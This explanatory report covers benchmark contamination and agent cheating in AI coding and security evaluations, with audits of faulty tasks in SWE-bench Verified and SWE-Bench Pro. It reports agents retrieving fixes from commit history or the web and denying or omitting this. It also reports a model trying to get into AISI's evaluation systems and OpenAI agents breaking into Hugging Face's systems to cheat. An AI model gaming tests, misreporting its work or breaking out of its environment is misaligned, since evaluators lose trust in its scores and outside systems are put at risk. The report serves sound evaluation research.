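Private tests can still give reason to doubt a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's report on V4 presents the model as competitive with leading American models. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and measured weaker results on some that the report left out, including PortBench, a held-out test of software engineering, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. Contamination of the public tests could explain the difference, but so could a developer choosing to report the benchmarks where its model does best.

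### Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers

A private task may stop being private the first time someone tests a hosted model on it. The harness has to send the model the instruction, the contents of each file the agent opens and the output of each command, so the model's developer receives the task along with the model's attempt, which may well be correct. The gold patch and the hidden tests stay with the tester, provided the agent can't read them. Jacovi and colleagues regard a task as compromised once the developer receives it, unless the developer has ruled out training on it.

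Two kinds of contract term can help. With a training exclusion, the developer may store the data but promises not to train on it. A zero-retention term is a promise not to store the data at all, which also protects the tasks if the developer's training policy changes later. Testers have to check which of a company's products the terms cover. In 2023, for example, OpenAI excluded some data sent through its API from training, but not data typed into ChatGPT. Anthropic lists user feedback and bug reports among the possible sources of training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a task could end up in training data if a tester reports a failed run.

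If a company offers no way to exclude test data from training, Jacovi and colleagues advise against testing its models, partly to pressure it into offering one. Testers who have to test the models anyway could use inexpensive tasks that they can discard afterwards. These precautions are unnecessary for models with published weights, because testers can run them on their own computers.

Contract terms depend on trust, because the tester can't see what the company does with the data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google tried with a small Gemini model. Both sides put their material into an enclave, a sealed computing environment in Google's cloud, and used cryptographic checks to confirm that it kept their data private. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the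 prompts or the responses.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation organization AVERI ran unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. Agent tests would probably be harder to run this way, because the files and programs the agent works with would also have to be inside the enclave or have a protected connection to it.

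### Tasks newer than the model

Some benchmarks keep adding tasks and record their dates. Testers then score each model only on tasks newer than its training cutoff, since it can't have memorized fixes written after that date. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) names LiveCodeBench, which does this with coding problems. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do it with repository tasks, which automated pipelines collect.

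A lower score on the fresh tasks doesn't prove memorization, because new tasks may be harder. The new tasks that Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini were harder, and this can make the score fall exactly at the cutoff.

Suppose a model's training data end on 31 January 2026. A benchmark has 160 tasks whose fixes date from the six months before that day and 160 from the six months after it. The model solves 60% of the older tasks and 45% of the newer ones. This gap looks like the effect of memory, but separating small fixes from large ones changes that interpretation.

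| Date of the fix | Small fixes solved | Large fixes solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 75 of 100 (75%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| February to July 2026 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 72 of 160 (45%) |

The model does equally well before and after the cutoff on fixes of the same size. The whole 15-point fall comes from the larger share of big fixes among the newer tasks, which could happen if the builders had added more complex projects in February. In practice, testers can't be sure they have found every difference in difficulty, but they could also check by testing an older model that had seen neither group.

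The dates can mislead. A developer may have posted a fix months before the project merged it, so a solution dated by its merge can look newer than it is. Companies also train models in stages, and later stages may include data from after the published cutoff.

Fresh tasks soon lose their value as newer models are trained on later data. In this example, if a second model had a cutoff of 30 April, only the tasks from May to July, perhaps 80 of them, would be new to it. A fair comparison of the two models would have to use only those tasks, and a score of 45% on 80 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Once a later model's cutoff has passed July, no clean tasks are left for it. The builders then have to collect more, and the faster they do so, the less time people have to check each one.

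Rewriting old tasks may take less work than collecting new ones. *RustMizan* (2026) deliberately trained three models on a benchmark of security flaws in code, which raised their scores, then retested them on altered versions of the code. The milder changes removed up to 71.2 points of the inflation in the score for finding the faulty lines. This is a best case, measured on models that had trained directly on the test. A developer could also train on the rewritten tasks once they were public.

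### Code with restrictive licences

Deng and colleagues tried to give their public tasks legal protection by taking them only from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use the code but require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. A company that wants to keep its model secret may prefer not to train on such code, in case a court decides that those terms apply to the model.

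The licences are a deterrent, but the code is still easy to download. OpenAI found milder contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-Bench Pro was also newer, so the licences may not be the reason. They clearly did not keep everything out of training data. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 has a warning about memorization next to the SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic's checks for Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some of the benchmark's problems. Selecting by licence also narrows the test, because it excludes projects with permissive licences, which include much widely used software.

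### Test tasks used for training

Reinforcement learning needs problems that a program can grade automatically, and agent benchmarks provide both such problems and the environments to run them in. Deng and colleagues cite work showing that SWE-bench-style tasks are suitable for training as well as testing. Vrdoljak and colleagues mention SWE-smith, which generates such tasks in large numbers for both purposes.

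Filtering web text doesn't protect a benchmark if a developer trains on the test tasks themselves. The model can learn to pass without seeing the gold patch, because training rewards any solution the grader accepts. It may even learn requirements that the instruction leaves out. Reinforcement learning can also weaken the statistical signs of contamination, so outsiders are unlikely to notice.

Training on tasks similar to the test tasks is harder to judge than training on the test tasks themselves. SWE-bench has 1,794 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who trained a model on those and tested it on the other 500 would not have trained on the test, but the model would have had a lot of practice on the same 12 projects. Its score would be a weaker measure of how well it works on unfamiliar code. Benchmark builders can avoid this by taking training and test tasks from different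 projects, though they still depend on developers to respect the division and report which tasks they used.

### Secrecy against outside checking

Keeping test problems secret reduces leaks, but it also hides mistakes in the problems. In July 2026, OpenAI examined the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken, mostly because of faulty tests or unclear instructions. Deng and colleagues designed the held-out set to mirror the public one. If it has the same rate of faults, about 260 of its 858 tasks are broken, but outsiders can't examine them to find out which.

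Outsiders know even less about benchmarks that AI companies keep for themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. Ganhotra points out that the company didn't disclose what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it. The people at the company who have the most reason to want a high score can also see the test. Ganhotra argues that companies should publish the results of audits and leakage checks with every score, including scores on internal benchmarks.

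Private tests can also go unused, because somebody has to run them for each new model. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five datasets whose leaderboards kept the answers hidden. For each dataset, they found an average of 4.2 models whose developers had cited it but used the public development data instead of submitting results to the leaderboard.

A common compromise is to publish some of the tasks. CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative part and keeping the rest private, and Vrdoljak and colleagues release about a quarter of their tasks so that others can inspect the method. How much reviewers can learn depends on the sample's size and how the builders choose it. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are faulty and the builders publish 24 at random. The chance that the sample contains no faulty tasks is about 5%. Finding no faults in the 24 would therefore make a fault rate of 30% very unlikely,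 but it wouldn't rule out a rate of nearly 10%. If the builders publish their best tasks instead, reviewers learn little about the others.

Builders can let a few independent reviewers see the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. That would catch many of the faults an open audit finds, though a few more people could then leak the tasks. It seems better than complete secrecy, given how many faults OpenAI found in a benchmark that people had already checked.

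| Practice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Accidental training on files that still contain the string | Almost nothing, but developers must filter and copies must keep the string |
| Filter on benchmark content | Training on copied questions, with or without a canary | A search for every known benchmark; misses unknown ones and many paraphrases |
| Encrypted files with a published key | Collection by automatic crawlers | A small inconvenience for users; no protection against anyone who uses the key |
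| Secrets generated for each run | Memorization of the final answer | Extra engineering; the method of solution can still leak |
| Held-out set | Training on the private tasks themselves | Someone must run every test, and outsiders can't find its errors |
| Newly written private tasks | Training on solutions that are already public | Expert authors and reviewers; many proposed tasks are rejected |
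| Training exclusion or zero retention | Reuse of tasks sent to a hosted model | Negotiation, and trust in the developer |
| Double-blind testing | Disclosure of the tasks to the developer and of the model to the tester | Special hardware and cooperation from both sides |
| Tasks newer than the training cutoff | Training on the solution, if the dates are right | Constant collection, small samples and uncertain comparisons of difficulty |
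| Rewritten tasks | Some of the benefit of memorized details | Work to confirm that each new version is still fair |
| Copyleft code | Possibly, use by developers who avoid legal risk | A narrower choice of projects; no technical barrier |
| Separate projects for training and testing | Practice on the projects used in the test | Fewer tasks for each purpose, and reliance on developers' disclosures |

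## How do agents find answers during a test, and what stops them?

An agent may be able to look up the answer to a task even if the task is newer than the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data end in January, a project fixes a bug in June, and a benchmark builder turns the fix into a task in July. An agent with internet access can still get the fix by downloading the project's current code. This run-time contamination depends on what the agent can reach during the test, so using recent tasks doesn't prevent it. The risk may grow as a benchmark ages, because people post solutions and copy the tasks to other sites.

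### Where the answers are

Some answers are on web pages about the benchmark. Builders often publish their questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models. They can make users ask for access, but as Han, Mankikar and colleagues point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), anyone with access can upload an open copy. Other answers are on pages about the existing problems that a benchmark reuses. Cybench, for example, consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a program to find a secret string called a flag. Contestants often post write-ups afterwards, and some contain the flag.

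For tasks from public code, the answer is also in every later version of the project. An agent can find it on GitHub, in a newer release of the software package, or in a web archive.

The environment may also contain the answer. A container for a repository task often holds the project's full history, including commits made after the base commit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the AI company Poolside noticed this when the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, while its scores on other benchmarks did not. The agent had been reading the fixes in the history. When the team removed the later commits, agents looked on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, the agents searched the rest of the web.

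Smaller leftovers can also expose answers or prompt agents to look for them. CAISI found that it had left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a task about a 2019 bug in the program jq. The container came with a newer version of jq without the bug. The agent could not reproduce the problem, inferred that someone had already solved it, and went looking for the solution.

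People who submit results to a leaderboard can also include answers with their agents. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed one company's entry because its agent program contained encrypted solutions. They removed another because the company had uploaded the test files along with its agent, which the company said was an accident.

What counts as an answer isn't always clear. In a Terminal-Bench task about path tracing, a method of rendering images, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it. Adams and colleagues would not simply call this cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of programming.

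### How often agents use them

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They logged the pages each agent retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if those pages included a copy of it on Hugging Face. All three agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, which tests advanced science.

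The contaminated questions might have been easier than the others, so the researchers asked those questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. They make up so little of Humanity's Last Exam that this drop changes the total score by half a point at most. However, the count of contaminated questions leaves out leaks on other sites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than each benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, which suggests that some newer pages contained leaked answers. But newer pages may also have contained legitimately useful information, and the date filter was imperfect.

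CAISI searched transcripts of tests it had already run. Language models flagged suspicious ones, and people checked every case that CAISI reported as successful cheating. On 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found four runs that succeeded with a solution from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which five models each attempted once, o3 solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 came across later commits in the project history, but CAISI found no case in which the model viewed the fix.

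The review also covered 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, where several models passed without exploiting the intended security flaw. In one case, the agent was supposed to use the flaw to make a server hang, but it overloaded the server instead. Blocking web access would not fix this, because the weakness is in the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark with 1,266 questions. Anthropic first reported 86.81% for a group of agents working together. In March 2026, an improved detection system flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still answered eight correctly but missed the other three, so the score fell to 86.57%.

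*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports a much higher rate. The study gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating, the second told the agent not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Every agent had web-search tools. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked all 1,518 transcripts, and a person settled the remaining disputes.

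| Instructions | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Share of tasks passed cleanly | Share of tasks with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Rule against looking up answers | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Detailed rule and threat of failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The middle row covers 21 models because one model ended most of its attempts almost immediately and the researchers excluded that run. This left 1,495 transcripts in the analysis.

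The agents in the first row had a search tool and weren't told not to use it to find solutions. The 37.1% is therefore the share of passes that are invalid as evidence of hacking skill, not the rate at which models knowingly break rules. The other two rows are better evidence of that rate.

Jain reports an even higher rate on SWE-Bench Pro. A language model reviewed 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which runs had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and a smaller share came from project history in the container.

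### Answers the agent didn't need

These percentages don't measure how much leaks raise a score, because agents often look up answers to problems they could have solved anyway. In the BrowseComp correction, only 3 of the 11 problems became failures once the leaks were gone.

Jain's figures follow the same pattern. When Cursor retested Opus 4.8 with the project history removed and internet access limited to sites that distribute software packages, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It solved about 100 fewer tasks, although it had retrieved the fix in roughly 400 of its earlier successful runs. The drop may overstate the effect of the leaks, since the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web. But some of the remaining successes may come from fixes the model memorized in training.

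In Dreadnode's experiment, agents given no rule against cheating passed 41.5% of attempts, but only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap of 15 percentage points to cheating. Yet when a rule discouraged cheating, agents passed 34% to 36% of the tasks without it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 8 such passes with no rule and 20 with the milder rule. A better estimate of how much cheating raised the pass rate is therefore 5 to 7 points, though each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions.

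### Why the rates differ so much

The rates differ partly because the researchers use different denominators. Dreadnode's 78 invalid passes are 37.1% of all passes under the first instructions, but 15.4% of all attempts. Including failed attempts to cheat raises the latter to 33.0%. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's rate on Cybench at about 0.3% of all logs, which is most fairly compared with the 15.4%. They also cite a study by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

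The studies also count different behaviour. In CAISI's four cases, the agent found a solution online and used it. Dreadnode flagged a run if the agent searched for the name of the challenge or competition, even if the search turned up nothing useful. The testing company Artificial Analysis applies a narrower rule to the Terminal-Bench runs in its index. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* does not count it as cheating if an agent looks for the solution, fails to find it and then works it out.

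An agent's tools probably also affect whether it finds answers. Dreadnode's agents could search the web directly, while CAISI's had to reach it through a terminal or a program. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low cheating rate on Cybench, because CAISI says its instructions there did not forbid looking up flags or write-ups.

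The choice of models is a more likely reason. CAISI's records included much older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Cursor closed the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro in its tests, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point and the newer Opus 4.8's fell by about 14. But neither Dreadnode nor the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found a consistent relationship between ability and cheating.

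A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its rate on another. The start-up Datacurve reviewed about 90 SWE-Bench Pro runs per model. VentureBeat reports that in this review, Claude Opus 4.7 had copied the fix from the project history in about 18% of its passes and Opus 4.6 in about 25%, while GPT-5.4 never did. Yet in Dreadnode's experiment without a rule, 8 of GPT-5.4's 10 passes showed signs of cheating. GPT-5.4 also attempted to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's security tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Datacurve used a language model to classify the runs and was promoting a rival benchmark, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

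### Closing the leaks

Removing commits made after the base commit takes little effort and doesn't make the test less realistic, since a developer at work can't see future commits either. Builders have to remove them from every branch and tag (version label), because either can lead to the fix. Some testers remove older commits too. Cursor removes the whole history until grading, and Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark supplies only the base commit. This is simpler to check, but the agent loses older commits that might explain why the code looks as it does. SWE-bench's builders now remove later history from their containers, but testers have to use the corrected versions. Cursor's copies predated that change.

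Internet access is harder to restrict without changing the task. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. It now runs coding tests offline, but in security tests it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Cursor blocks everything except package registries, the public services that distribute packages.

Package registries can also leak answers, because they offer later releases of the project under test. Testers can prevent this with a mirror, their own copy of the registry, if it leaves out releases that contain the fix. Someone must build and maintain the mirror, because it still has to include the versions of other packages that the task needs.

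Restrictions can also remove help that a person would have. Agents in CAISI's security tests consulted software documentation and a public database of factored numbers, both of which the agency considers legitimate. One Terminal-Bench task requires a video from YouTube, so it can't run offline. AISI leaves the internet on in some security tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Without it, a test may underestimate what the model could do in an attack.

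A blocklist bars only sites known to contain answers and leaves the rest of the web available. It works as long as the list is complete, but keeping it complete is difficult because anyone can post another copy of the answers. Anthropic used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam and still had to mark some answers wrong after reviewing the transcripts. Blocking a whole site can also break the test. When Poolside tried to block GitHub, parts of its setup needed the site to install software, and agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there.

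Keeping grader files out of reach and protecting the grading process have fewer drawbacks, because they take away nothing that a developer would normally have. Datacurve adds DeepSWE's tests only at grading time and never gives the agent the reference solution. The agent's code may also run during grading and could interfere with it, so Terminal-Bench 4.1 runs that code in a separate process with limited permissions.

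All these barriers can fail. During one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model used an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also mentions this incident. Testers should therefore check that their isolation works.

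### Rules and transcript review

Writing clear instructions takes almost no effort. When CAISI reviewed its instructions, it found that some rules were missing and others were too broad. In CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows agents to inspect the source code but not to look for analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks.

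Under the strictest instructions in Dreadnode's tests, the number of attempts that involved a web search for answers fell from 161 to 25. But attempts in which agents looked for the flag in the test's own files rose slightly, from 15 to 20, and eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. A threat may also discourage legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks cleanly under the milder rule and 14 under the stricter one, though this drop may be due to chance. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks through chance alone, and among 22 models, one larger difference may be chance too.

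Other instructions can work against such a rule. Jain notes that the model tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Someone therefore has to check what the agents did. Asking them is unreliable, because models in AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The transcript is better evidence because it also records the agent's actions, but a long test produces too much text for people to read in full. Dreadnode's transcripts averaged about 111 messages each.

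CAISI uses several language models as first reviewers. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and refined their instructions as people checked the results. The reviewers were more accurate when given the intended solution, the run's pass or fail result, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Disagreements between reviewers helped CAISI find unclear rules. The agency still recommends human inspection and warns that its system may have missed cases.

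Dreadnode's reviewer missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so the team added the pattern-matching program. That program raised false alarms because a command to read the flag may be cheating when the agent runs it on its own computer but is the goal of the exercise on the system it has broken into.

### Rescoring

Once reviewers confirm that an agent used a leaked answer, testers can mark the task as failed or run it again without the leak. Marking it as failed avoids a second run and gives agents no credit for breaking the rules. Terminal-Bench marks these tasks as failed on its leaderboard. It requires a transcript for every passing run, has a language model check each transcript, and lets submitters challenge the verdict.

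The drawback of scoring a run as zero is that it counts the agent as unable to solve the task. If Anthropic had marked all 11 BrowseComp problems as failed, the score would have dropped by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. A repeat run gives a better estimate of ability, provided the tester has found every copy of the answer. The extra run is worth doing for a safety decision, where underestimating a model can be dangerous. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of tasks passed cleanly next to the ordinary pass rate, so that readers can at least see how many results are in doubt.

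If too many runs are affected, testers may prefer to replace the benchmark. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When the company replaced it with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Removing copied solutions may explain some of that change, but DeepSWE also has different and longer tasks, so the new ranking can't show how much.

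By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced DeepSWE with a version of FrontierCode, a benchmark with unpublished tasks from real open-source projects. Agents have internet access, but an attempt scores zero if checks find that the agent looked up the original fix.

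## Can real code repositories supply fair test tasks?

A task can be unfair even if the agent can't look up the answer. In a fair task, a correct fix runs in the environment, and the hidden tests accept it and reject wrong ones. Most programming benchmarks take their code, instructions and tests from real repositories, where developers wrote them for other purposes.

Benchmark builders like using repositories because users and developers have already supplied the problem, the solution and the tests. The code is as large, old and untidy as the software people use at work, which is hard to imitate in an exercise. A script can also collect hundreds of these tasks.

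### Rebuilding the environment

Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, describe a system whose language-model agents build benchmark tasks from a written specification. One of its tasks comes from a Java project called SOS, in which a developer had fixed a bug that made an identifier too long. The steps are much the same when people do the work:

1. Choose a merged change that fixes a bug and also adds or alters a test.
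2. Fix the starting point at the commit before the change, and split the change into a test patch and the gold patch.
3. Rebuild the dependencies in a container, including the right version of Java and every library the project needs.
4. Run the tests. The new test must fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, and the existing tests must keep passing. BenchMeUp also checks that the new test fails again without the fix and that an empty patch doesn't pass.
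5. Repeat all of this in a fresh container, using only the saved files and scripts.

Repeating the stages in a fresh container catches many faults. Of the 198 tasks that BenchMeUp built, 108 had at least one stage that worked in the agent's own container but failed in a fresh one. In 82 of the 170 failures, the build relied on something left over in the old container. For example, an agent might install a library while trying things out and leave it out of the setup script. In another 47, the test scripts failed. BenchMeUp sent each failure back to the agent and accepted the task only once it worked. The 198 tasks cover four kinds of software work, including compiler tuning, so the figure isn't specific to bug fixing. However, it comes from one inexpensive model's drafts, and human builders may make fewer or more such mistakes.

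Rebuilding the dependencies is difficult because no single file lists them all. In *EnvAgent*, Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) point out that the requirements are scattered across documentation, build scripts and source code, which may contradict each other. A project may list its Python packages but omit a system library they need. Installing one package can also break another. On 54 repositories, the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code produced a working container for 23.5 on average, and a system designed for the task did so for 43.5. In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that another specialized system succeeded on 75% of 112 repositories. If builders drop the projects that fail, their benchmark will probably lean towards software that is easy to install.

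A container may start even though its environment is set up incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues warn that a test suite may silently skip tests because an optional package is missing. Builders therefore need to check that every expected test ran and that none failed.

Working environments can also stop working over time. By the time Bouzenia and Pradel tried existing software tools on their 196 finished tasks, seven were unusable, in some cases because an outside project had removed a file or a newer version of Python's package installer was incompatible. Saving a snapshot of the whole container prevents much of this. Epoch AI, a research group, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

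A perfectly repeatable task can still be unfair, because a broken task can produce the same wrong result every time. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

### Two tasks that reject correct fixes

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares `a` as a string, the diagram should show `a : String`. An agent could fix this in many ways, but the hidden test file imports `get_annotation`, a function the developers added in their own fix. If the agent gave its function a different name, or didn't need a new function,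 Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

The issue never mentions get_annotation. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, and human reviewers later screened this task for SWE-bench Verified, but neither step removed it.

The second example is from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, 0 is an answer, and a user reported that the function left it out. An agent can fix this with a short check. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues at once and extended the function to composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime), which is a much bigger job. For example, the function would now have to find all four numbers below 15 whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15 (1, 4,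 11 and 14).

The benchmark's instruction includes only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The builders could fix the pyreverse task by testing the tool's output instead of its internal functions, and the SymPy task by leaving out the tests for the other two issues. But someone has to notice the faults first, and running the gold patches doesn't reveal them, because both patches pass.

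### The two OpenAI audits

Those examples come from an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

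That is about 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the tests were too strict about how to write the solution, as in the pylint example. In another 26, like the SymPy task, the tests checked for functions that the instruction didn't mention. The remaining seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because a strong model kept failing them, not to all 500. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a task harder, so such tests were bound to be more common in this group. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Since o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, their tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable fix, although o3 may have remembered some of the answers. But their tests may well be too weak, and OpenAI's selection would tend to miss this flaw because weak tests make tasks easier.

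A fault rate of 16.4% matters most when scores are high. If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, an agent that solves everything else will score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. An agent that solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 79.4%. It would rank below an agent that solves only 90% of the sound tasks but has memorized the fixes for 31 faulty ones, which would score 81.4%.

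These faults remained even though three experts had independently examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks when OpenAI and the benchmark's creators prepared SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Reviewers who have the gold patch can easily overlook hidden requirements, because the patch's choices can seem natural.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews.

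In the first review, OpenAI gave agents based on Codex access to each task's repository and environment. The agents could run the tests and look at nearby code, which helped them separate real gaps in the instruction from details that a programmer could work out. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

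In the second, five engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 286 flagged by a filter | The same 286 |
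| Who decided | At least six engineers per task, then a second team | Agents, then one researcher | Five engineers per task |
| Judged faulty | About 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of tasks reviewed | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The percentages for SWE-Bench Pro are out of all 731 tasks, but neither review covered the 445 that the filter had passed. If the filter missed faults, the true rate is higher. But reviewers who know that every task they see has been flagged may be quicker to call one broken. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have tested both possibilities.

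The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. Engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Without these tasks, the two totals fall to roughly 25% and 23%, close to the result of an outside audit of the whole set. According to that audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, either because they are ambiguous or because the tests demand details such as exact class names. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

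After its own audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, less than five months after making it.

### Tests that accept incomplete fixes

Developers usually write a test for the case they have just repaired, so a patch can pass it and still fail on other inputs. Adding tests can show how often this happens. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage adds tests for code that the original tests never run. The second creates deliberately wrong versions of the fix and looks for tests that catch them. Together, the stages strengthened the tests for 251 tasks, including 53 that the first stage had not improved.

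The researchers then examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. In 46%, the logic was wrong but happened to work on the tested cases. Another 29% fixed the main case but missed related places in the code. The rest mixed up data types or failed on boundary cases, such as an empty list.

However, new tests will reject valid alternative patches if their writer treats everything the gold patch does as a requirement. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the newly rejected patches before using the lower scores.

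Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to produce a wrong patch that would pass each task's tests. This worked for 14 of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%) and, with a single try at each, for 5 of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection used to train agents. These results don't establish how often agents submit such patches when they are honestly trying to fix the bug.

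Rajan therefore looked at the results of 134 models submitted to SWE-bench Verified. On average, their solve rate was 14 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on other tasks with the same difficulty rating. Wrong patches that passed the weak tests could explain this gap, but the weakly tested tasks may also be easier in ways the ratings miss. The 134 results aren't independent evidence about whether those tasks are easier, because they all come from the same small set of tasks.

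Sometimes the weakness is in the script that reads the test results. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 of BenchMeUp's tasks by hand and found six in which the overall check missed special cases. In one, a patch could change a test so that the system skipped it, and the check accepted the patch because no test failed.

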